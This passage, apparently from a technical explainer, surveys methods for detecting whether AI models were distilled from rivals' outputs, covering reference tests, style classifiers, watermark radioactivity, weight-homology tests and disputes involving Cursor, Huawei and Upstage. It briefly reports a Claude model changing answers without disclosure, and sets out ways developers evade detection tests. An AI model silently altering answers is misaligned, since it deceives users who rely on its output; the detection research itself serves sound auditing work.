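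In most of these experiments, the student was trained on one teacher's outputs in its last round of training. US agencies say the accused developers drew on many American models at once. The margin test could fail in that case. If a student learned equally from Claude and GPT, its scores for both would rise and the gap between them would be close to zero, so the test would miss the copying.

The same thing can happen if the teachers resemble one another. Suppose a student learned from DeepSeek-R1, and R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1. The student would have some of o1's habits even though its developer never used o1. Rawat and colleagues warn that today's leading models are probably linked in chains like this.

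Paraphrasing the training data weakens the evidence too. Chen and Du trained some suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. The suspects' scores fell when the teacher wrote the paraphrases, and fell further when a different model, Mistral, wrote them. The test still flagged all these suspects at the 0.05 significance level, but their scores lay in the gap between the scores of the distilled and independent shadows. Chen and Du restored a clear result by training new shadows on paraphrased text, but a real auditor might not know that the developer had paraphrased anything. Nobody has worked out which model the reference-based method would identify as the teacher if one model wrote the data and another rewrote it.

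A developer can also change the teacher's style through the instructions it sends. Rawat and colleagues trained four students on answers that a Llama model had written to an unusual template, and their method identified the teacher for only two of them. When they gave each candidate teacher some of the student's answers to imitate, the method identified the teacher for three.

A teacher's influence can remain detectable after later training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested twelve public models that other people had built from two of R1's known students. Ten of them had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any new text from R1. A method called SCOUT traced all twelve to R1 and correctly found no link to R1 in the two base models from before the distillation. On maths questions, Rawat and colleagues'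 method did equally well when the reference was one of those base models. But when the reference was the student already trained on R1's text, it found only three of the twelve. The comparison then covered only the later training, in which R1 mostly played no part.

An auditor therefore needs a reference from shortly before the alleged distillation. With a much older one, the comparison includes everything the developer has done since, such as pretraining on newer web pages that quote the teacher. If a model picked up Claude's answers from such pages, $H_0$ is strictly false, and a good test should reject it. But none of these tests can distinguish deliberate distillation from contamination, bought transcripts or an intermediate teacher.

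A test can also miss a teacher that only graded the student's answers, a case that Li and colleagues leave to future work.

### Why the auditor needs the weights

If an interface secretly forwarded an auditor's requests to Claude, the test would find an extremely close match to Claude even if the developer's own model had never trained on Claude's text. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude.

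Milder interference can also ruin a test that relies on text alone. *AgentProv* (2026) examined the related problem of testing whether a host is really running the model it advertises. When the host added its own system prompt, two existing text-based tests wrongly flagged honest hosts 67% and 53% of the time. A new test based on which software tools the model used was wrong 7% of the time.

A suspect model's settings also affect distillation tests. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) describes DistillTrace, a test for models that handle both images and text. It works in the opposite direction from the reference-based test, measuring how probable the suspect's answers are under the teacher, compared with the answers of four unrelated models. It needs only text from the suspect, and a closed model's owner already has the teacher's probabilities, so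 Anthropic or OpenAI could run such a test against any rival. But it caught only 33% of 64 distilled models at a false-positive rate of 1%. That figure fell to 12% when the researchers changed the suspects' system prompts, and to 10% when they changed how the suspects picked each token from their probabilities.

Downloadable weights solve these problems, because the auditor can run the model offline and choose the system prompt and settings. The auditor can also compute the exact probability the model assigns to any text, which the reference-based test and the best version of the shadow-model test require. But the result applies to the published weights, which may differ from the model the developer serves to its customers.

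### Results for the accused models

Rawat and colleagues applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, the model that started the dispute. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers. The researchers say this raises the possibility that R1 learned from one of them, but they call their work on R1 preliminary.

The researchers also tried a test specific to o1, which uses an unusual number of characters outside the basic English set, such as typographic symbols. They gave each suspect model o1's answers in two forms, one with these characters intact and one with each replaced by a code, and compared the losses. A student of o1 should have a lower loss on the original characters. The gap was 0.94 for R1, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for four students that the researchers had trained on o1 and −0.07 to 0.04 for nine models that they didn't expect to have learned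 from o1.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the reference for R1 was poor. It was an older DeepSeek model with 16 billion weights, against R1's 685 billion. The choice of reference can change the gap a lot. For OpenAI's own open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 0.32 with one reference and 0.83 with another. The comparison also covers all the training that separates R1 from the older model, and DeepSeek says R1's base model may have learned from OpenAI answers on web pages. The result therefore supports the view that text from OpenAI's models reached R1, but not that DeepSeek collected it on purpose. One of the paper's six authors works for OpenAI, which also helped fund the research, but the code is public, so others can repeat the test.

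The same researchers got a cleaner result for Alibaba's QwQ-32B because they could use the model's own preview version as the reference. DeepSeek-R1, released between the two versions of QwQ, ranked first by a wide margin among the possible teachers. If the result is right, Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on the output of another Chinese company's downloadable model.

For newer models, the published evidence comes from writing style. Style classifiers are older than the tests above, and researchers first built them to identify which model wrote a text. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted separate copies of a small language model to text from GPT, Claude and Gemini, and attributed each new text to the family whose copy predicted it best. They tried this on six public models with known teachers, and the method attributed the largest share of each model's texts, between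 63% and 94%, to its teacher's family. They then tested commercial models, with these results.

| Model | Texts most like GPT | Most like Claude | Most like Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 31.5% | 63.6% | 4.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.2% | 84.7% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.6% |
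| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

The texts from the Chinese models came through DeepInfra, a separate company that hosts open-weight models, so the resemblance is unlikely to come from the developers forwarding prompts to another model.

A more serious problem is that the classifier had to assign every text to GPT, Claude or Gemini, even if the text wasn't much like any of them. It also tends to label uncertain cases as Claude. In a harder trial with five model families, new subjects and newer model versions, it attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude.

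Ko and colleagues counted the texts that none of the three adapted versions predicted better than the original model. These made up at most 0.4% of texts for the Chinese models in the table, compared with 68% and 75% for two models with no reported distillation from GPT, Claude or Gemini. The low figures seem to point to distillation, but the measure must also reflect something else, because the figure was as high as 30% among the six confirmed students, and the accused models can hardly be more distilled than those. The two comparison models are small and date from 2024, and recent models may all have come to write more alike.

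Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used leading AI models as the classifiers. They had 34 models each write 75 stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked the classifiers to identify the source of each text without a list of options. The three best classifiers, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude.

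Part of the reason may be that the classifiers default to a famous name when they don't recognise a model. Even Fable 5.2 named the right company for only 35% of texts from the other eight companies. It recognised Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 in 93% and 77% of cases, but it couldn't have learned K3's style because its knowledge cutoff is June 2026, a month before K3 came out.

The classifiers' explanations are some evidence against this. For most open-weight models that they misidentified as Claude, they cited few of Claude's distinctive habits. For K3 and GLM-5.3 they cited several, including dry wit, and they found these habits much less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift, so K3's writing probably did move towards Claude's.

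One of the other results has some outside support. Both studies found that Grok 4.7 writes like GPT, and Elon Musk has testified that his company xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic attributes far more exchanges to Alibaba than to anyone else, but Desai and colleagues' classifiers attributed most of the texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. However, training on the skills Anthropic says Alibaba was after, such as software engineering, might have little effect on how a model writes a short story.

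Neither study can check the White House's claim that K3 learned from Fable in particular, because the classifiers are poor at telling one Claude model from another. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Neither study reports how often its method would wrongly indicate that one model learned from another.

The reference-based test would suit this question better. Kimi K2.5 is older than Fable, and the weights of both K2.5 and K3 can be downloaded. An auditor could measure whether K3 improved over K2.5 more on Fable's answers than on those of older Claude models, although the two sets of answers may be too similar to show a clear difference. The test would work best with Fable's full reasoning traces, which Anthropic has, so Anthropic could run it without Moonshot's cooperation.

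## Can a company mark its model's outputs so that copying shows?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers can't see but anyone with the secret key can detect. A new model trained on marked text picks up a faint version of the pattern, which the key's owner can look for.

Watermarking avoids the main weakness of tests without marks, which is that an auditor has to guess how closely a model would resemble the teacher if it hadn't been trained on the teacher's outputs. The watermark's owner picks the key at random, so a model that never learned from marked text can match it only by chance. An auditor can calculate the probability of such a match.

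### The green list

Researchers at the University of Maryland published the best-known scheme in 2023. Before the model picks each token, software combines the last few tokens with the secret key and feeds the result into a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the software adds a small bonus, $\delta$, to the raw score of every green token. The lists change at each step because the preceding tokens change.

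Suppose the model has written "The train was late and", and it gives "crowded" and "noisy" a probability of 50% each. If only "crowded" is green, a bonus of 3 multiplies its odds by $e^3 \approx 20$ and raises its probability to about 95%. If the model has instead written "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 99.99%. Even if "Paris" is red and every alternative is green, that probability falls only to about 99.8%. The mark is therefore found mostly where several words would fit, and there is little of it in text that needs exact wording, such as most computer code.

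To test a text, the owner uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens counted, $g$ is the number of green ones, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step. An unmarked text should have about $\gamma T$ green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the green count differs from $\gamma T$ by chance, so $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which $g$ exceeds $\gamma T$.

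If $\gamma = 0.5$ and 520 tokens out of 1,000 are green, the excess is 20 and the standard deviation is 15.8, so $z$ is about 1.3. Unmarked text would score that high about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence. If 5,200 out of 10,000 are green, the share is still 52%, but the excess is 200 and the standard deviation is 50, so $z = 4$. Unmarked text would score that high about one time in 30,000. An excess of only half a percentage point would take 160,000 tokens to reach $z = 4$, which matters because a student model's lean toward green tokens is much weaker than its teacher's.

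The formula treats each token as a separate coin toss, which is wrong when text repeats. Suppose a 1,000-token contract uses the phrase "terms and conditions" 120 times. The same preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so if "conditions" is green once, it is green all 120 times. If the other 880 tokens split evenly, the green total is 560 and $z$ is 3.8, even though the contract is unmarked and the excess comes only from "conditions" happening to be on that list. The auditor must therefore count each combination of a token and its preceding tokens only once. The auditor must also exclude tokens that a suspect model could have copied from a marked prompt, since a model that was never trained on marked outputs would copy them just as readily.

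### How a student picks up the mark

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, at Meta and several French institutions, showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a language model trained on marked text inherits a detectable trace. They called this effect radioactivity, a term borrowed from earlier work on marked images.

The student doesn't have the key. But if "late and crowded" appears more often in the marked text than it otherwise would, training makes the student a little more likely to write "crowded" after "late and". Over millions of tokens it learns many such preferences, and more of them match the key than would by chance. The lists for different preceding tokens are unrelated, so the student doesn't learn the rule behind them, and its preferences match the key more often than chance only after sequences that appeared in its marked training text.

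Running the ordinary detector on the student's output is therefore not enough, because most of the tokens would follow sequences that weren't in the marked text the student trained on, and they would dilute the signal. If the student's weights are available, Sander and colleagues feed it marked text from the teacher and check whether each next token it predicts is green. If they can only prompt the student, they count only the tokens that follow sequences common in the teacher's marked output. They count up to millions of tokens.

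In their main experiment, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The researchers trained student models on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. With access to a student's weights, they could detect training on marked text with a p-value below $10^{-5}$ when only 5% of the training text was marked. The mark hardly affected what the students learned. Their average score on four benchmarks was 15.7% after training on fully marked text and 15.8% after training on unmarked text, so a developer would be unlikely to notice the mark from the scores.

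Records of the suspect's requests make the test much stronger, even if the suspect threw most of the answers away. With 5% of the training text marked, the p-value was around $10^{-6}$ when one in a thousand of the logged answers had been used in training, and below $10^{-30}$ when one in ten had. Anthropic has logs of the traffic it attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and all three publish weights for many of their models. Anthropic could run this version of the test on any of those models that had been trained on marked text.

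Copying is much harder to detect when the auditor can only question the student. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) ran the text-only test from 2024 on students they had trained entirely on marked text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 29% of them when the key used one preceding token and 1.3% when the key used three.

### Writing a mark that the student will learn

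The ordinary green list gives every green token the same bonus, including words so unlikely that the student will hardly ever see them. In February 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Maryland proposed putting the bonus where it would teach the student most. The method that Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) describe in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* uses a small proxy model as a stand-in for the unknown student. It estimates how much training on each possible next token would raise the proxy's overall preference for green tokens, and adjusts the teacher's score for token $t$ in proportion to

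$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L\big), \qquad L = \sum_{i \in S} q_i$$

where $q_t$ is the probability the proxy gives to the token, $S$ is the green list, and $\mathbb{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. $L$ is the total probability of all the green tokens. If $L$ is 0.6, a green word with a probability of 0.5 gets $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, and a red word with a probability of 0.3 gets $0.3 \times (-0.6) = -0.18$. A rare green word with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0004, so the method doesn't push the teacher into odd vocabulary.

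Xu and colleagues also use a more cautious p-value, $\exp(-2n(\bar g-\gamma)^2)$, where $n$ is the number of positions tested and $\bar g$ is the green share. For 5,200 green tokens in 10,000, this p-value is about 0.0003, roughly ten times the one from the ordinary $z$ test.

They tested the method on school maths problems with a teacher of 7 billion weights and students of 3 billion. In the hardest test, the student came from a different model family than the proxy, and the auditor saw only the student's text and had none of its training data. The new method detected copying in 55% of 100 students, compared with 24% for an ordinary green list that reduced the teacher's accuracy by about as much. Neither method wrongly flagged any of 100 students trained on unmarked answers, though with only 100 models tested, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

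With a mark of that strength, the teacher got 67% of the problems right, compared with about 80% with a weaker mark. A company is unlikely to accept that loss for all its customers, and Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to requests that look like harvesting. A developer that collected some answers through accounts the company didn't suspect would then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text. In their experiments, the signal weakened as the share of marked text fell.

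A mark doesn't have to lower quality at all. When a model could write either "crowded" or "noisy", the software uses a random number to pick one, and the key can supply that number. In one version, the key assigns each candidate word a number $r$ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the word with the largest $r^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the word's probability. If "crowded" has $p=0.6$ and $r=0.4$, it scores 0.22. If "noisy" has $p=0.4$ and $r=0.7$, it scores 0.41 and is picked. Averaged over all possible keys, each word is still picked with probability $p$. But the chosen words tend to have high values of $r$, which somebody with the key can check.

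### Watermark Basins

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues at Meta published a study that used marks of this quality-preserving kind and looked for a better way to detect them in a student that an auditor can only question. They first compared the weights of two students, trained on marked and unmarked versions of the same teacher's answers. Both students' weights shifted in much the same direction as they learned the task, but the marked student's weights also shifted slightly in another direction, which depended on the key. The researchers call the region where the marked student ends up a watermark basin.

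An auditor without the weights can't measure that shift, so the researchers estimate it from text. They take a small model of their own, the probe, and calculate how its weights would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely. They do the same for answers the teacher writes under the real key and under each of 999 unused decoy keys. These changes are mostly alike because all the answers deal with similar problems, so the researchers subtract the directions that 43 ordinary public models have in common. They then rank the 1,000 keys by how closely the remainder of each key's change matches the remainder of the suspect's. If the real key comes first, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

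They trained 50 students from each of 24 starting models, the largest with 8.2 billion weights, on 1,900 marked solutions to maths problems. The table shows the share of the 1,200 students that each text-only test detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Preceding tokens the key uses | Watermark Basins | The 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the maths, and Chang and colleagues conclude that a developer could evade the test only by giving up the ability it wanted. Their results for students built on Qwen3-8B-Base don't fit that conclusion. Those students got 87% of a set of school problems right, but with the three-token key the test caught only 24% of these students.

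Further training can hide the mark from a text-only test. With a one-token key and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught all the students both before further training and after reinforcement learning. It caught only 16% after one kind of additional fine-tuning on unmarked text and 1% after another. The test that uses the student's weights caught 97% and 82% of the same students, so the mark was still there. The comparison slightly favors the weights-based test, because the researchers gave it the exact answers the students had trained on. In a supplementary experiment, rewriting the teacher's answers before training also weakened the signal in the student's text but left a recoverable one in its weights.

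Mixing marked text with unmarked text also makes copying much harder to detect. With a three-token key, the text-only test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training answers were marked, but it detected more than 90% of student models once three-quarters were marked. US agencies say the accused developers drew on many American models, so possibly no single company's mark reached a large share of their data.

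The auditor also has to ask questions close to the subject the student was trained on. The researchers tested 100 student models trained on maths with five sets of questions, using a one-token key and a 1% false-positive rate. They caught all the students with new problems from the collection the training data came from, 74% with a different set of competition problems, 14% with school problems, 5% with coding questions and 1% with ordinary conversation. A company that had logged the suspect's requests would know which subjects to try.

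Decoy keys let an auditor reach a p-value of 0.001 with much less computing. Without a mark, the auditor would need 999 shadow models for each suspect. Chang and colleagues spent about 450 hours on a single graphics chip preparing their 1,000 keys for one teacher, and would then need about 1.6 hours for each suspect. The auditor also doesn't have to guess what an innocent developer might have built, because if the real key had no influence on a model's training, that key is no more likely to come first than any decoy.

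That guarantee holds on average over all the keys a company could draw, but a company uses only one or a few. When the researchers set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%, the typical key had a rate of 4.3% on 129 clean samples, which came from the 43 public models at three settings. One key in ten had a rate of about 10% or more, and the worst key's rate was 23 to 26%. Some of that spread is due to chance because there were so few samples. Still, before a company accuses anyone, it should test its own key on many models that can't have learned from its outputs.

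### Planted phrases and facts

A cruder method is to plant something that no other source contains, such as an invented fact or an odd phrase. In December 2010, Google attached unrelated web pages to about 100 nonsense search terms, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, later showed the same pages for several of them. Microsoft replied that Bing had learned from the browsing of its own customers, some of whom used Google. The test proved that Google's results had reached Bing, but the companies still disagreed about how they got there, and an AI company would face the same problem.

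Suppose a company plants 20 invented details, such as the middle name of a fictional chemist, and picks each from 1,000 equally plausible versions. A model that has never seen them would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching two or more. A judge could follow that reasoning far more easily than the geometry of a watermark basin.

This method works only if the student model memorises the planted details. Models memorise text roughly in proportion to how often it appears in their training data, as Xu and colleagues note, so the student may not memorise a detail that occurs in only a handful of answers. If the company repeats the detail thousands of times, the student's developer is more likely to notice and delete it. Invented facts also mislead honest customers. And each planted detail loses its value once the company has used it in public, because anyone can then copy it.

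### Who marks text?

For years companies had a commercial reason not to mark their text. In an April 2023 OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, according to internal documents quoted by Willison (2024). The EU's AI Act has weakened that reason by requiring every provider to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. The requirement is meant to tell people that a machine wrote something, and any use against distillation is a by-product.

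Google DeepMind published its method for marking text, SynthID-Text, in 2024 after testing it on part of the traffic to Gemini. Google signed the EU's code of practice on marking in July 2026, as Massin announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026).

Anthropic signed the same code and uses a version of SynthID-Text, which changes only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports no effect on quality in internal tests. The company currently lists 19 marked models, including Fable 5 and several versions of Opus. The mark applies worldwide, including to customers who use the programming interface or a cloud provider. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the mark may be unreliable for six older models under some customer settings.

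OpenAI's mark is much less useful against distillers. The company's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that OpenAI applies its system, textGrain, to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the EU, and leaves it off by default for customers of its programming interface. A proxy service that sends requests through the interface, or through ChatGPT accounts in Singapore, would therefore normally get unmarked text.

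OpenAI has reported that its detector finds the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, according to Desmarais in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules*. After somebody replaces a tenth of the words with synonyms, detection of 400-token passages falls from 92% to 66%. The detector also wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked passages, so if it flagged ten of 1,000 answers from a suspect model, that would not be evidence of copying. To find a student model's slight preference for the tokens the mark favours, an auditor has to pool the token counts from all the answers, which requires the key or a tool built for the purpose.

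There is some evidence that Claude's kind of mark would carry over to a student. Chang and colleagues included SynthID in their tests, and their method detected 96% of the students trained on text with that mark, using a three-token key and a 1% false-positive rate. But those students learned maths from written-out reasoning. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of its mark than some other kinds of text, and that software engineering was among the skills Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax were trying to copy. Kimi K3 also has more than 300 times as many weights as the largest students in these experiments.

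Marking can't help with the models already in dispute. Anthropic began marking text in August, and all the exchanges it has counted date from July or earlier. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Unless Anthropic was using a mark it hasn't disclosed, no test can find one in K3 or Qwen 3.7. A model released in 2027 would be worth testing if its developer was still collecting Claude's answers after the summer of 2026.

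### Can outsiders trust the company that holds the key?

Only the key's owner can run most of these tests, and the owner is usually the accuser. A dishonest company could try one key after another on a rival's model and report only the best result. With 1,000 keys, the chance that at least one gives a p-value of 0.001 or lower is about 63%, even if the rival is innocent. A company could also produce a misleading result less deliberately, by testing several subjects and publishing only the one that worked.

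The company can rule out the first kind of cheating by publishing a cryptographic hash of its key in advance. A hash is a short code that anyone with the key can compute but nobody can turn back into the key. The company couldn't later swap in a different key, because the hash wouldn't match. It could also give the key to an independent auditor who chooses the questions and runs the test. That carries some risk, because anyone with the key can write marked text as well as detect it. If the key leaked, someone could spread marked text for an innocent developer to scrape.

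Anthropic has opened its own detector to approved organisations, including regulators, law enforcement agencies and independent researchers. That is a start, but the detector checks whether Claude helped write a given text, while testing for radioactivity requires scoring a model.

A test could correctly detect Anthropic's mark and still implicate the wrong developer. The mark is the same for every customer, so a developer's model can pick it up through contamination even if the developer never used Claude. This will happen more often as more companies mark their text, and a sensitive test may eventually find several companies' marks in every new model.

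Marking the outputs of suspected accounts with a separate key would largely solve this problem. Ordinary web pages wouldn't contain that mark, so finding it in a model would tie the model to those accounts, or to someone who had bought or published their transcripts. But Anthropic tells customers that they can't be traced through the watermark, and a separate key for some accounts would weaken that promise.

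### Secretly changing the answers

In a September 2026 advisory, US security agencies suggested a more aggressive step, which is for companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected harvesters. An alteration can serve as a planted mark or simply make the answers worse to train on. The argument for keeping the alterations secret is that a distiller who knows which answers are altered will discard them or switch to another account.

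Some of the people who get altered answers will be innocent. Even with the low false-positive rate that Anthropic reports for its extraction classifier, a busy service could alter thousands of honest customers' answers every day. This can be worse than blocking their requests, because a customer who doesn't notice that an answer is subtly worse can't complain and may use it in a product or a medical summary. Proxy networks make such mistakes more likely because they mix distillation with requests from ordinary users, who may not know that their reseller is breaking the rules.

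Anthropic faced a backlash from customers in June 2026, the month Claude Fable 5 came out, because the model changed some answers without disclosure. The same objection applies to altering answers for distillers, because people who rely on a model, including researchers who measure its abilities, need to know that they are getting the product the company describes.

At its strongest, the agencies' advice is to deliberately degrade answers. This is hard to defend unless the company is nearly certain who is asking, and in that case it could close the account instead. A watermark that preserves quality, applied under a separate key, would give the company evidence without giving a wrongly suspected customer a worse answer. The watermark would still be secret from the individual customer, but the company could say in its terms of service that it uses such marks.

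## Could a developer prove what its model was trained on?

A developer accused of distillation could answer the charge by giving an auditor access to its weights or training records. The weights can show whether the model is a modified copy of another. The records can show what text it was trained on, if the auditor can verify that they are genuine and complete.

### How to recognise a modified copy

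A new model's weights start as random numbers, which training then adjusts. Training a finished model further preserves most of the arrangement of those numbers. Starting from a different set of random numbers leads to a different arrangement, even if the training text is the same.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that two models began from independent random weights. Each layer of a network has thousands of "hidden units", numbered in an arbitrary order. If a developer swaps units 5 and 900 along with all their connections, the model's output doesn't change. There is therefore no reason for unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in a separately trained model, but it should resemble unit 5 in a modified copy.

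The auditor pairs each unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. If $\pi(i)$ is the number of the unit paired with unit $i$, and $h$ is the number of units, the score is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

The score is 1 if every unit's partner has the same number, and near zero on average for independent models. If there are five units and only the first two have swapped partners, the sum is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.9. With ten units, independent models would match in perfect order about once in 3.6 million cases. A real layer has many more units, so it can give overwhelming evidence.

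Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 2. The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible ones, even though one of the models had gone through another 750 billion tokens of training after its developers copied Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

A developer could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after copying a model. The researchers' second test realigns the units before comparing them, but it doesn't give an exact p-value. Adding noise to the weights does little to hide the copying. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, added noise to the numbers that represent each token in a small Llama model. When the noise was as large as those numbers, the model scored no better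 than chance on a knowledge test, but its similarity score was still 99% of the maximum.

None of these tests detects distillation. A student with its own random starting weights counts as independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition, however much of the teacher's text it learned from. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) checked this with very small models, and its weight test separated all the modified copies from nine distilled students. Zhang and Goldstein also found no significant relation between models they had trained on the same text from different random starting weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a public tool for comparing weights and calls distillation "invisible to weight forensics by construction".

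If Moonshot showed that Kimi K3 shares no weights with Claude, that would rule out one form of theft but would not address Anthropic's actual accusation. Weight comparison is more useful for tracing what a model inherited. For example, a model built on Kimi K2.5 also inherits whatever K2.5 learned from its teacher models.

### Cursor, Huawei and Upstage

Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, released Composer 2 in March 2026 without disclosing that it had built the model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It confirmed this only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who had examined the model. Cursor had a commercial licence through a hosting company,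 so the complaint was about disclosure. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from its own training, but nobody outside the company could check that figure without its records.

Cursor disclosed the base model for the next version, Composer 2.5, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data Cursor used to train it further as undisclosed.

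In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which control how the model relates tokens to one another. The group plotted this spread from the first layer to the last and compared the curves of different models. Most pairs had a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7, but Pangu and Qwen averaged 0.927.

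That is suggestive, but much weaker than a match between thousands of hidden units. Each curve has one point per layer, so the comparison rests on a few dozen numbers, and neighbouring layers are often alike, which makes high correlations more likely by chance. Twelve models also make 66 pairs, and one pair must have the highest score. Correlations within Alibaba's own Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. However, Pangu and Qwen were also closely alike in another part of the network, which supports Yoon and colleagues' case.

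The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but it could have done so without using the weights. Huawei's laboratory replied that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers' analysis later went offline. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu as a model of "unclear origin".

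The dispute over Upstage, a South Korean company, ended more clearly. The South Korean government had chosen Upstage's Solar Open 100B for a programme that required companies to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, the head of another Korean AI company claimed that Solar was derived from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which are short lists of numbers that rescale the signals inside a network.

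Cosine similarity, the measure behind this figure, is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers that are all about the same size. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.8, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 97%, although the second tends to be low where the first is high and their correlation is −0.79. A similarity of 96.8% means little until somebody has measured the similarity between models known to be unrelated.

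The day after the accusation, Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, and to about 2,000 more on a livestream, Digital Today reported. Such records are good evidence against a charge of copying weights, because a model trained from scratch starts out predicting text no better than chance and improves gradually, whereas one that began as GLM would have been competent almost immediately. A dishonest company could edit a log fairly easily, but early checkpoints are harder to fake because an auditor can compare them with GLM's public weights and with the later checkpoints.

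The accuser apologised and accepted that a few similar layers couldn't prove the models shared weights, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends*. But Upstage had only answered a question about weights, and Solar could have passed the same examination even if Upstage had trained it from scratch on GLM's answers.

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool for such disputes, and they considered a false accusation worse than a missed copy. The tool reports how unrelated models score and gives no verdict in doubtful cases. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons with models that weren't the suspect's parent, though its true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3%.

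### Tracing a model by the order of its training data

Outsiders can't compare the weights of a model like Composer 2, because Cursor doesn't publish them. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace a model's ancestry from its answers. A palimpsest is a parchment that has been scraped and written over, with the older text still faintly visible. Similarly, language models retain recent training text slightly better than earlier text, and copies of a model keep some of that pattern.

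Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random. The owner of the original model takes a sample of its training passages $x_i$, each with its position $t_i$ in the order, and computes

$$\phi = \text{rank correlation between } \log\frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)} \text{ and } t_i$$

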